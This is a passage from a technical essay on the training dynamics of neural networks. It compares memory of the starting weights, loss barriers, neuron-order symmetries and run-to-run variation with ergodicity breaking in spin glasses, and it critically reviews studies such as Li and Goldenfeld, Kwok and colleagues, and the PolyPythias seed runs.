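Calling this broken ergodicity is also difficult, because there is no ensemble average to compare a run with. The bottom of the trough is infinitely long, so no Boltzmann distribution along it can have a total probability of 1. Assuming in advance that very large weights are improbable fixes this. With a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, the ensemble average of the output for $(1, -1)$ is 0, while the run from $(3, 0)$ always gives 3.

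### Li and Goldenfeld's transition

Li and Goldenfeld solved the same problem for networks with very many weights. In their model, a linear "teacher" with $d$ random weights labels $N$ random inputs, and each label includes noise of variance $D$. A linear "student", also with $d$ weights, learns from these examples by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, each example has a fixed probability of entering the batch. They let $d$ and $N$ go to infinity with the ratio $\alpha = d/N$ fixed.

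To measure memory, they calculated the response $R(\tau)$: the share of a small push to a weight that remains after a further training time $\tau$. With fewer weights than examples ($\alpha < 1$), the response decays to zero. With more weights than examples it never does, and levels off at

$$R(\tau \to \infty) = \frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha} .$$

The two-weight network has $\alpha = 2$, so half of a push should remain. Suppose training has reached $(1, 1)$ and someone raises the first weight to 2. Further training takes the weights from $(2, 1)$ to $(1.5, 0.5)$, so half of the increase in the first weight remains.

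The general formula counts the directions that the data leave free. In a space of $d$ dimensions, $N$ random inputs span $N$ directions, so a share

$$\frac{d - N}{d} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha} = \frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha}$$

is left over. Training cancels the part of the push that lies along the inputs and does not touch the rest. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, had already described these leftover directions as a "frozen subspace" and calculated the same share. They found frozen directions in deep linear networks with a single output too, and in networks with one hidden layer whose first layer of weights stays fixed at random values. Li and Goldenfeld added the analysis of the change at $\alpha = 1$ as a phase transition.

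On one side of that transition the starting weights affect the final error on unseen examples, and on the other they do not. If $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the starting weights and $r$ the mean square of the teacher's weights, the long-run error is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{D}{1 - \alpha} \quad (\alpha < 1), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha}\,(\sigma_0^2 + r) + \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}\, D \quad (\alpha > 1) .$$

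Near $\alpha = 1$ the error becomes very large, because the student has barely enough weights to fit the noise in its labels and can fit it only with extreme weight values. The student's settling time grows as $1/(1-\alpha)^2$. Smaller batches slow training but don't change the final error. In simulations with 1,000 examples, the errors agreed with these formulas.

Some values for $r = 1$ and $D = 0.1$ show how much the start matters:

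| Weights per example, $\alpha$ | Share of a push that remains | Error from zero weights | Error when $\sigma_0^2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 1.28 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.73 |

When the student has two weights per example and starting weights as large as the teacher's, training it to a perfect fit leaves it with an error above 1.10, which is the error it would have if it always answered zero.

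Li and Goldenfeld's formula casts doubt on their argument that broken ergodicity helps large networks generalize by confining them near their starting weights, which limits how much noise they can fit. The memory term in the formula is an error that grows with $\alpha$. The noise term does fall as $\alpha$ increases, but Advani and Saxe offer another reason for that: with more weights per example, the data no longer contain directions of very small variation, which amplify noise the most. Starting from small weights limits the error from memory, but the student still learns nothing about the teacher in the frozen directions.

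### What a penalty on large weights does

Adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ to the loss of the two-weight network tilts the bottom of the trough towards the point where the weights are equal. The difference between them now shrinks:

$$w_1(t) - w_2(t) = \big( w_1(0) - w_2(0) \big)\, e^{-\lambda t} ,$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. Every run ends at the same point, where both weights equal $4/(4 + \lambda)$. For $\lambda = 0.01$ this is 0.9975, so the network still fits its example almost perfectly, and its output for $(1, -1)$ is 0 whatever the start.

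However, the network forgets its starting point much more slowly than it fits the data. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the error on the training example halves about every 0.17 units of time, while the initial difference halves every 69 units, or about 690 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. If engineers stop the run as soon as the network fits its data, nearly all of that difference remains.

The same thing happens in Li and Goldenfeld's model. The penalty multiplies the response by $e^{-\lambda \tau}$, so the plateau slowly decays to zero, and their formula for the long-run error no longer contains the starting weights. Even an extremely weak penalty does this eventually. If training runs to its end under a penalty and the penalty then shrinks towards zero, the weights approach the smallest ones that fit the data exactly. *Deep learning* (2021) explains that gradient descent without a penalty reaches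 the same weights when it starts from zero. If the penalty is exactly zero from the beginning, the final weights still depend on the starting weights.

Whether a penalized network counts as non-ergodic therefore depends on how long the run lasts compared with $1/\lambda$, just as whether a finite magnet does depends on the observation time. The barriers around a pure state grow with the size of the magnet, but $1/\lambda$ is the same for a network of any size, so making the network larger does not make its memory of the starting point permanent.

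Experiments also show that a penalty can remove the effect of the starting weights. In *Minnorm training* (2018), the test error of an ordinary network with a frozen subspace grew with the scale of its starting weights. When a training method shrank the weights in that subspace, the error no longer depended on that scale, and the network eventually did as well as one from which the researchers had deleted the frozen part by hand.

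### Memory in deeper networks

In a network with several layers, the weights can retain a trace of their starting values that has no effect on the network's behaviour. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers has output $uvx$. Under gradient flow, $u^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value for any dataset, so it is a conservation law in Nguyen and Montúfar's full sense. If the data require $uv = 2$, training may end at $(u, v) = (2, 1)$ or $(1, 2)$, depending on the start, but the network computes $2x$ in both cases.

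This kind of memory is also less secure. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $uv$, a step of finite size $\eta$ multiplies $u^2 - v^2$ by $1 - \eta^2 g^2$. As long as the steps are small enough for training to be stable, each step with a nonzero gradient erases a little of the memory. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) shows more generally that, in networks with continuous symmetries, gradient noise can move the weights along directions in which the loss does not change. Gradient noise never does this in linear regression. Once a network fits every example exactly, though, $g$ is zero and no more of the memory is erased.

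Penalties affect conserved quantities in large networks much as they do in the two-weight example. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives that if adding a constant to a set of weights doesn't change the loss, the sum of those weights decays exponentially, at a rate proportional to the penalty. The paper's formulas for conserved quantities closely matched how they changed during the training of VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network.

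*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) tested whether the scale of the starting weights still matters after long training. With a low learning rate, the differences between scales were essentially unchanged after 5,000 passes through the data, so a perfect fit and long training are not enough to erase them. A higher learning rate, smaller batches or a weight penalty made the networks forget more. The effect of batch size is the main difference from linear regression, probably because an example's gradient in a deep network depends on the current weights, so a direction in weight space that is free at one moment may not stay free.

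Engineers choose the scale of the starting weights, so that scale is part of the protocol. The experiment therefore does not show how quickly training erases the differences between two seeds with the same scale.

### One flat region instead of many states

Li and Goldenfeld compare their transition to the onset of superconductivity. In an ordinary metal, a current dies away once the voltage is removed, because the electrons keep scattering, but in a superconductor it persists. The student's response has the same mathematical form as the conductivity in the London model, an early theory of superconductors, with $(\alpha - 1)/\alpha$ in place of the density of superconducting electrons. They therefore call this fraction the network's "rigidity".

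The mathematics matches, but the match requires few assumptions. The London model describes electrons that accelerate freely, without friction. Likewise, nothing brings a weight back after a push in a free direction. This is close to the opposite of rigidity in the ordinary sense, and it also differs from how a spin glass behaves. If a brief, weak field disturbs a few spins in a pure state, they relax back into that state's pattern. In the linear network, the part of any push that lies along the free directions moves the weights permanently, however small it is.

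Its loss is also convex, so on a straight line between two sets of weights the loss never rises above its value at the higher end. All the exact fits therefore belong to one connected flat region. Li and Goldenfeld mention isolated minima as one cause of the confinement, but a convex loss cannot have separate minima. They also suggest that, under a penalty, gradient noise helps training escape from sharp minima to flatter ones. That cannot happen here because the penalized loss has only one minimum.

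The result is exact for this model and shows that training can depend permanently on its starting point without any barriers. This counts as strong ergodicity breaking under the definition used for mean-field glasses, because the weights always partly resemble their starting values. However, the model does not age, meaning its response to a push depends only on the time since the push, not on how long training had already lasted.

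Unlike the states of a spin glass, the end points of many runs would also spread continuously over the flat region, and halving the starting weights would halve the spread. A small change at the start leads to a change at the end that is no larger, so the linear model cannot explain why tiny early changes made Kwok and colleagues' deep networks diverge.

If a barrier is defined as a rise in loss along the straight line between two sets of weights, all exact fits of a linear network lie in a single basin. Their outputs for a new input can still differ by any amount, so two trained networks in the same basin can behave very differently.

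## When two trained networks lie in different basins

In a linear network with a single layer of weights, two runs never have a barrier between them, but in networks with more layers they may. Researchers usually test whether two of these deeper networks have reached separate minima by measuring the loss along a straight line between their weights.

If $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of two trained networks, the barrier between them is

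$$B(\theta, \theta') = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \Big[ L\big(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha L(\theta) - (1-\alpha) L(\theta') \Big] .$$

At $\alpha = 1/2$, every weight is the average of the two networks' weights. The last two terms subtract the rise in loss due only to moving towards the worse network. Kwok and colleagues evaluate this formula at 11 evenly spaced points. Two networks share a basin if the barrier between them is close to zero.

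Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, use an older formula that subtracts the average of the two end losses from the highest loss on the path. If the ends have losses of 0.1 and 0.5 and the loss climbs steadily between them, the older formula gives a barrier of 0.2 and the newer one gives zero. Two runs of the same training usually end with nearly equal losses, so the formulas usually agree.

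Basins defined in this way do not divide up weight space as neatly as states divide up a spin glass, because two networks can each share a basin with a third without sharing one with each other. For example, a network with output $uvx$ that should output 0 when $x = 1$ has loss $(uv)^2$. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$ share a basin, and so do $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. But the loss halfway between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ is 0.0625, so those two points do not share a basin.

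In spin-glass physics, the barrier between two configurations is the smallest climb in energy needed to get from one to the other by any route. The barrier between two networks is instead the climb in loss along one particular route, the straight line between their weights. (Spins that can only be up or down have no such line between their configurations, because there is nothing halfway between up and down.) Two networks with a high barrier between them may therefore still be connected by another route with a smaller climb.

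### Copies of one network that look separate

Suppose a network has two hidden neurons and no nonlinearity, and should output 2 when its input is 1. Its loss is

$$L = (2 - u_1 v_1 - u_2 v_2)^2 ,$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the weights into and out of neuron $i$. In network A, the first neuron has weights $(2, 1)$ and the second has $(0, 0)$. In network B, the neurons have changed places. Both networks compute $2x$. Halfway between them, each neuron has weights $(1, 0.5)$, the output is 1 instead of 2, and the loss is 1. There is a barrier of 1 between two networks that behave identically.

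A curved path avoids it. Let

$$(u_1, v_1) = (2\cos\phi,\, \cos\phi) , \qquad (u_2, v_2) = (2\sin\phi,\, \sin\phi) ,$$

and turn $\phi$ from 0 to 90 degrees. The output for an input of 1 is $2\cos^2\phi + 2\sin^2\phi = 2$ throughout, so the loss stays at zero while the second neuron gradually takes over from the first.

The same reordering works in networks with a nonlinearity $\eta$. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, write it out for a network with two layers of weights, $W_2\,\eta(W_1 x)$. A permutation matrix $P$ reorders the hidden neurons, and the next layer undoes the change:

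$$W_2 P^{\top} \eta(P W_1 x) = W_2 P^{\top} P\, \eta(W_1 x) = W_2\, \eta(W_1 x) .$$

A layer of $h$ neurons has $h!$ possible orders, which is 3,628,800 for 10 neurons and more than $10^{1166}$ for 512. With several hidden layers, the counts for each layer multiply. Random starting weights do not favour any order, so even two runs that learned the same function would almost certainly have their neurons in different orders.

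Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Loss Landscapes through the Lens of Spin Glass Theory*, measured the barriers that reordering alone creates. They swapped pairs of neurons in networks with 5, 10 or 20 hidden neurons, then followed the straight line from each network to its reordered copy. The barrier rose with the number of swaps and, for the same number of swaps, was lower in networks with more neurons.

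In a spin glass with no external field, physicists count a state and the same state with every spin flipped as one pair. If we count network minima separately when they differ only in the order of the $h$ neurons in a hidden layer, we get at least $h!$ "states" for a single function, even if the landscape is otherwise simple.

### Curved paths and alignment

In 2018, groups led by Felix Draxler and Timur Garipov found curved paths of nearly constant loss between independently trained networks. In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the loss would also stay nearly constant along a straight line if the networks were wide enough and their neurons were first put in matching order. In 2022, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues published algorithms for matching the neurons and used them to remove the loss barrier along the straight line between some independently trained networks.

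Their success depended on network width. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that success required a version of the image-recognition network ResNet-20 with 32 times the standard width. Kiss and colleagues found that large barriers remained after alignment at one or two times the standard width.

Transformers have symmetries besides neuron order. For example, one can rotate the vector that passes from layer to layer and adjust the weights to compensate. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from separate random starts and measured the barriers between them on unseen data after different kinds of alignment.

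| Alignment | Barrier, image transformers | Barrier, language transformers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Matching by activity | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Matching by weights | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with reordering only in the path between layers | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations as well | 0.00 | 0.41 |

For the language models, a barrier of 4.35 means the worst network on the line gives the correct next piece of text a probability typically about 77 times lower than the original networks do. After the best alignment, the factor is about 1.5. None of these transformations changes what either network computes, so most of the original barrier came from how the weights represented the function. However, the language result comes from only two small models, and the best method tunes the alignment to lower the loss near the middle of the line.

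Alignment may be unnecessary for very wide networks. Ito and colleagues averaged the weights of independently trained networks without reordering them. At 32 times the standard width, the averaged ResNet-20 lost only about 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. Its loss barrier was 0.087 after they rescaled the outputs, compared with 0.173 after alignment.

They explain this by showing that, in wide networks with $L$ layers, the averaged network's output is close to

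$$f_{\mathrm{mid}}(x) = \left( \tfrac{1}{2} \right)^{L} \big( f_A(x) + f_B(x) \big) .$$

The network with two hidden neurons obeys this formula exactly. It has two layers, and A and B both compute $2x$, so the midpoint computes $(2x + 2x)/4 = x$. The midpoint contains both networks side by side, each at reduced strength. Multiplying all the outputs by the same positive number does not change which class scores highest, so the reduction does not affect classification. But a low barrier between very wide networks is weak evidence that they learned the same thing, because the midpoint can work by combining two different networks.

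Matching performance on the data can also mislead because, as Bürgin and colleagues point out, the inputs a network receives often vary in relatively few directions. Changing the weights can then barely affect the outputs on those inputs but greatly affect the outputs on others. Such approximate symmetries can survive even in networks whose design rules out exact reordering.

### Changing a single weight

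Runs with different seeds differ in so many ways that they cannot show how small a difference is enough to separate two networks. Kwok and colleagues removed every source of chance and then added back a single change. They fixed the starting weights, the order of the data, the random alterations to images and the arithmetic of the hardware, and confirmed that two such runs produced exactly the same network. The experiment then had four steps:

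1. Train a network up to step $t$.
2. Copy it and add a small perturbation to the weights of one copy.
3. Train both copies to the end on identical batches.
4. Measure the barrier between them.

Each perturbation was scaled to the overall size of the starting weights. Some perturbations were random in every direction, while others followed the gradient of one extra batch to imitate an additional training step. The main experiments used a ResNet-20 with about a million weights and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

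At the start of training, a gradient perturbation of 0.01 per cent reliably led to a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then applied perturbations of that scale to fewer and fewer weights, and changing just one was still enough. The change was well below the discrepancies that graphics processors introduce by themselves, so fixing every seed on ordinary hardware does not ensure that repeated runs will end in the same basin.

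The sensitivity faded quickly. The same perturbations led to much lower barriers when they came 0.5 per cent of the way through training, at about step 125 of 25,000, while the learning rate was still rising towards its full value. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10 per cent produced any barrier. Raising the learning rate more slowly and using a wider, shallower network both made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the sensitivity at the start.

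With the rest of the run fixed, changing one weight leads to a different outcome, much as reshuffling the data would. But the share of runs that end in each basin could stay exactly the same, so this doesn't mean that one weight determines which basins are likely.

#### What remains after alignment

Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers between the perturbed copies. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the copies had learned different functions, and note that the same algorithm helps somewhat with networks that have different starting weights. The failure proves little by itself, because the algorithm looks for the order that brings the weights closest together, which may not be the order with the lowest barrier. The barrier it finds is therefore only an upper bound on the lowest one that reordering could reach. Kwok and colleagues' network was also only about twice the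 standard width, and at that width Kiss and colleagues' networks also kept large barriers after alignment.

Two other measurements are more convincing. Kwok and colleagues compared the outputs of each network's last block on 1,000 images, using a measure that neuron order does not affect. Pairs of copies with higher barriers between them differed more. Averaging two copies' predictions also improved accuracy more for pairs that differed more, which would not happen if the copies differed only in neuron order. So at least some of these barriers separate networks that compute different functions.

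#### Divergence that is not exponential

In a textbook chaotic system, a small difference $\varepsilon$ at first grows exponentially:

$$\| \theta_t - \theta'_t \| \approx \| \varepsilon \|\, e^{\lambda t} .$$

Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth in either the distance or the barrier, although they call their finding the butterfly effect, after the popular image of chaos. The curves for perturbations of different sizes were also nearly indistinguishable. Under exponential growth, a perturbation a hundred times smaller than another should stay a hundred times smaller until the growth levels off. Training is extremely sensitive at the start, but the usual theory of chaos does not describe how the copies separate. Kwok and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

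#### Pretrained networks

Networks that start from the weights of an earlier run are usually far more stable. Kwok and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned perturbed copies on CIFAR-10. After long pretraining, the barriers were 0.00 for perturbations up to 1 per cent. The copies still moved far apart, ending at a distance of 39.4 after a perturbation of 0.001 per cent and 40.4 after one of 1 per cent. The same kind of network developed large barriers when trained from random weights.

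Even the smallest perturbation led to different final weights, but they were still in the same basin. Two trained networks can therefore be far apart in weight space with no loss barrier between them.

Longer pretraining does not always help. For the language model BERT, Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint gave the highest barriers. OLMo, a language model with a billion weights, also became less stable with more pretraining when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. Among image transformers of the same size, one with an extra round of training had barriers about ten times as high as one without it. They suspect that long pretraining can fit a network too closely to its original data and leave it brittle, but they did not test this explanation. (The fine-tuning results are averages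 of only two runs.)

### Sorting trained networks into a tree

The states of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model form a tree, and Liao and colleagues looked for a similar arrangement among trained networks. They trained networks with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, 100 or 200 times for each setting, and measured the distance between every pair of trained networks.

With stochastic gradient descent, the distances formed a single narrow peak. With Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, they formed one peak for networks of up to 256 hidden neurons, several for 512, and five for 1,024. Liao and colleagues then used hierarchical clustering to sort the networks into a tree. At 1,024 neurons, a group of similar networks stood out, a pattern the researchers likened to replica symmetry breaking.

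The tree is not evidence for this. Clustering software starts with each network in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one remains. The record of those merges is always a tree, even when the data are points scattered at random.

Physicists have a stricter test, which *Replica-symmetry breaking in dynamical glasses* explains. In a true tree, the two largest distances among any three members must be equal. The paper also describes a system that has replica symmetry breaking but fails this test. Saying that states form a tree is therefore a much stronger claim than saying that their overlaps vary, and Liao and colleagues did not test for a tree.

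Data with no structure can also pass the test, because three equal distances pass automatically and points scattered at random in a space with many dimensions are all about equally far apart. At 1,024 neurons, the distances between Liao and colleagues' networks trained by stochastic gradient descent averaged 51.44 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so nearly every triangle is almost equilateral. Evidence for a real tree would be many triangles with two equal long sides and a clearly shorter third, more than in suitable comparison data. In *Replica Symmetry Breaking in Bipartite Spin Glasses and Neural Networks*, Hartnett, Parker and Geist (2018) examined a network's outputs, not its weights. They found that the outputs of a network trained on handwritten digits were arranged in a more tree-like way than the digits themselves.

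Liao and colleagues could have compared their trained networks with the same networks before training. With the standard initialization they used, two independently initialized networks with 1,024 neurons are already about 43 apart. Much of the distance of 51 after training could therefore come from initialization.

Another comparison would keep the length of each trained network's weight vector but make its direction random. Suppose some runs end with weight vectors of length 60 and others with length 63, all in unrelated directions. The distance between two runs is then $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, where $a$ and $b$ are their lengths, so the distances form three separate peaks, at 84.9, 87.0 and 89.1. The shorter runs would look like a tight group even though the landscape had no clusters. The Adam runs with 1,024 neurons had an average distance of 86.26 and a standard deviation of 2.26, so differences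 in length of this size could matter.

Two further problems weaken the result. Liao and colleagues say they reordered their solutions with the clustering algorithm to reduce the effect of neuron order, but that algorithm groups whole networks and does not match their neurons. In an appendix, a set of plots labelled Adam has a single peak at every size and exactly the same averages and deviations as the plots for stochastic gradient descent, so one of the labels is presumably wrong.

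Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, tried a more direct comparison with spin glasses. They trained 64 small networks on modular addition, planning to align them in pairs and study the distribution of their overlaps. Their alignment program reordered the weights but not the biases, which changed what the networks computed, so they drew no conclusion. They also cite earlier work showing that aligning every pair of networks in a collection does not always produce an ordering that works for all of them together. Distances measured after pairwise alignment may therefore not correspond to positions in a single shared space.

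One of the measurements did not depend on the faulty program. In the group of 16 networks that all learned the task, pairs agreed on an average of 2.3 per cent of unseen examples while the networks were only memorizing. After the networks had generalized, every pair agreed on all 7,661 unseen examples, so the 16 runs had reached the same answer to the task, however their weights were arranged.

### Whether separate states survive

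Whether trained networks occupy many separate states depends on which routes between them count.

| Test for separation | What experiments have found |
|---|---|
| Straight line between the weights as trained | Usually separate after random starts; often together after fine-tuning from the same weights |
| Straight line after alignment | Very wide networks and some small transformers come together; ResNet-20 near its standard width does not, with the methods tried |
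| Any path | Curved low-loss paths join independently trained networks, and perhaps most or all minima |

The claim that two trained networks lie in different basins holds up best under the first test, but that test counts reordered copies of one function as separate. The claim holds for some networks under the second test, though better alignments could change that. It mostly fails for large networks under the third test, which is closest to the physicists' own definition.

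The effect of size also counts against the comparison, because the barriers around a pure state are higher in larger magnets, while the barriers researchers have measured between networks tend to be lower when the layers are wider.

A wider network can have a zero-loss path between two solutions where a narrower one has none, as the network with two hidden neurons shows. With only one neuron, weights of $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$ both give the output $2x$. Any path between them must pass through a point where the first weight is zero, and the loss there is 4, which makes it a barrier in the physicists' sense. With a second neuron, the curved path from before, continued to 180 degrees, connects the two solutions at zero loss, because the second neuron supplies the output while the first passes through zero.

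Networks that are too small for their data, or that are trained with a strong penalty on large weights, may still have barriers on every path. Ersoy and Wiesner trapped their runs in a network of the second kind. For large networks that fit their data exactly, "basin" is the more accurate word, and it describes the loss along a straight line. But training will not necessarily follow a path just because it has no barrier. Draxler's and Garipov's groups had to search for their curved paths, and a run that has reached zero loss has no gradient to move it along one.

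## When runs of the same training behave differently

Researchers have to compare two networks' behavior as well as their weights to tell whether the runs ended up equivalent, because neither the distance nor the loss barrier between the weights shows this.

Equivalence can mean three things. The loosest is an equal average score. The score of a network $h$ on $n$ test examples is its share of right answers,

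$$A(h) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[ h(x_i) = y_i \big] ,$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. A stricter meaning is the same answer to each input, which researchers measure by the agreement between two networks:

$$a(h, h') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[ h(x_i) = h'(x_i) \big] .$$

The strictest meaning adds the same behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, which differ in kind from the training examples.

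Two networks with equal scores can give different answers. If each is right on 84 per cent of the examples, they may agree on anything from 68 to 100 per cent of them. Even if they agree on every familiar input, they may differ on unfamiliar ones, as the networks with two weights showed.

### Equal scores, unequal behaviour

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured all three kinds of equivalence in the same runs. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final classifier. The unfamiliar inputs were sentence pairs that mislead a network that relies only on shared words. For example, "the judge thanked the actor" does not imply "the actor thanked the judge".

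| Kind of equivalence | Result for the 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Average score | Between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent |
| Answer to each familiar input | Two runs agree on 93.1 per cent of examples, on average |
| Unfamiliar inputs (subject and object swapped) | Between 0 and 66.2 per cent right |

The runs agreed on familiar inputs far more than their scores required. All 100 were right on 66 per cent of the examples and wrong on another 5 per cent. The worst run applied the shortcut to every swapped sentence rather than guessing, which would have given a score of 50 per cent. Unfamiliar inputs don't always produce such differences, however, since the runs were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of unfamiliar sentence.

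McCoy and colleagues think the loss probably has many local minima that attract training equally. That is possible, but copies fine-tuned from the same weights often share a basin, so the runs could also differ without any loss barrier between them.

Image classifiers show more clearly that networks can score equally well yet give different answers. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* repeated one training procedure 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the 10,000 test images, but almost all of this difference was luck. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 per cent. The networks' true accuracy on images of this kind is therefore nearly the same.

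They do not make the same mistakes, though. One image got the right label in 36.2 per cent of runs and another in 60.7 per cent. If success on one had nothing to do with success on the other, both would be right in 21.97 per cent of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83. When errors are independent in this way, the variance of the score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i (1 - \varepsilon_i) ,$$

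where $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get example $i$ wrong. This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the runs had one of 0.149.

Spin-glass states also agree in bulk quantities while differing spin by spin, but these classifiers lack the correlations that distinguish one state from another. In a magnet with two very different states, a few spins are enough to identify the sample's state and so predict the other spins. Likewise, if the classifiers fell into two large groups with opposite answers on many images, an error on one image would predict errors on others. But among some 50 million pairs of test images, errors depart from independence by more than 2 percentage points in only five pairs, which rules out such groups.

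This result holds for long, stable training and for test images like the training images. When training is short or unstable, or the test images come from a different source, some runs really are more accurate than others.

### Language models that develop alike

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest evidence that language-model training is consistent. It covers fifty runs of Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seeds changed the starting weights and which examples went into each batch. At each size, the runs reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, except for two of the largest models.

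Agreement on individual answers was only moderate. van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{a - a_0}{1 - a_0} ,$$

where $a_0$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It rose to about 0.7 near step 1,000 of 143,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If a test has four options and the models choose each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of the questions. The early peak probably reflects shared ignorance: van der Wal and colleagues suspect that at that stage all the models choose the same wrong answers.

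The networks' internal activity also developed similarly across runs. Small classifiers trained on this activity could detect information such as parts of speech and names, which appeared at about the same steps in different runs. Van der Wal and colleagues also used statistics of the weights to divide training into stages. All but the two exceptions went through these stages in order. The exceptions left the usual sequence long before their scores worsened. They fell back to an earlier stage, their loss spiked and their accuracy dropped.

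Those two runs failed rather than settling into another equally good solution. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a similar case, in which eight runs of an ordinary language-model training differed only in starting weights and data order. The paper measures their quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave a model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. Five runs ended between 19.0 and 19.7, and three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The successful runs form a tight group, but the failures do not form a second one, because they are further from each other than the best of them is from the successes.

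Larger models can also have stable average scores that hide differences between runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion weights, each with a different random seed, averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of benchmarks. But the effect of an extra training stage on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across the seeds, so a single seed could have suggested that the stage hurts grammar or that it helps. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in benchmark accuracy between runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, even when the order of the data was fixed.

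The final loss usually varies less between runs than the predictions do. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) repeatedly trained a model with 300 million weights and found a standard deviation of only 0.008 in its final loss. Averaging the predictions of several runs still improved them, so the runs must have made different predictions.

In a much smaller model, the overall organization was also similar across seeds. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) measured how each of the model's 16 attention heads affected its predictions. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in the text. The same kinds of text had similar patterns of effects in all four runs, but different heads produced them. Heads in the same layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, just as neurons can, so some of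 that difference may be only in how the heads are numbered. The evidence is limited to a model with two layers and 3 million weights, and it relies partly on comparing two-dimensional maps by eye.

### Growing apart while improving

Final scores do not show whether runs have been alike all along or have become alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the ten Pythia seeds at each size through training. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For a context $c$, they measured the difference between two runs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

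$$D(p, p') = \sum_{s} p(s \mid c)\, \ln \frac{p(s \mid c)}{p'(s \mid c)} ,$$

which is zero when the two runs give every token the same probability. They then averaged over contexts and pairs of runs.

At first the runs are alike because they all give every token about the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256 they become more alike as they learn how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they diverge sharply as they begin to use the context. After that they slowly converge again, and larger models do so faster. The smallest models hardly reconverge and end training about as different from each other as they began.

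The models improved throughout, even as their predictions diverged. This can happen when models err in opposite directions. Suppose only two words can come next, and the right probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Two untrained models each give both words 0.5, so their divergence is zero and each has an average loss of 0.69. Later, one gives the first word 0.6, which is too low, and the other gives it 0.95, which is too high. Their losses have fallen to 0.59 and 0.64, but the divergence between them has risen to 0.56.

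Fehlauer and colleagues also found that convergence was uneven. The runs' predictions became similar for common tokens and for function words such as "the" and "of". They were less similar for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for rare tokens they ended further apart than they had started. The average divergence can therefore be small even when runs differ greatly on unusual text. The five seeds included one of the two failed runs at 410 million weights, which probably made the largest models look less alike than they would have with only normal runs.

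### Runs that split into two groups

Runs differ much more sharply on some abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each network size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not.

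This matters for a dispute about large language models. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly when models reach a certain size, and researchers disagree about whether the jumps are real. If a share $p$ of runs succeeds, the average score is

$$\bar{A} = p\,A_{\text{success}} + (1 - p)\,A_{\text{failure}} .$$

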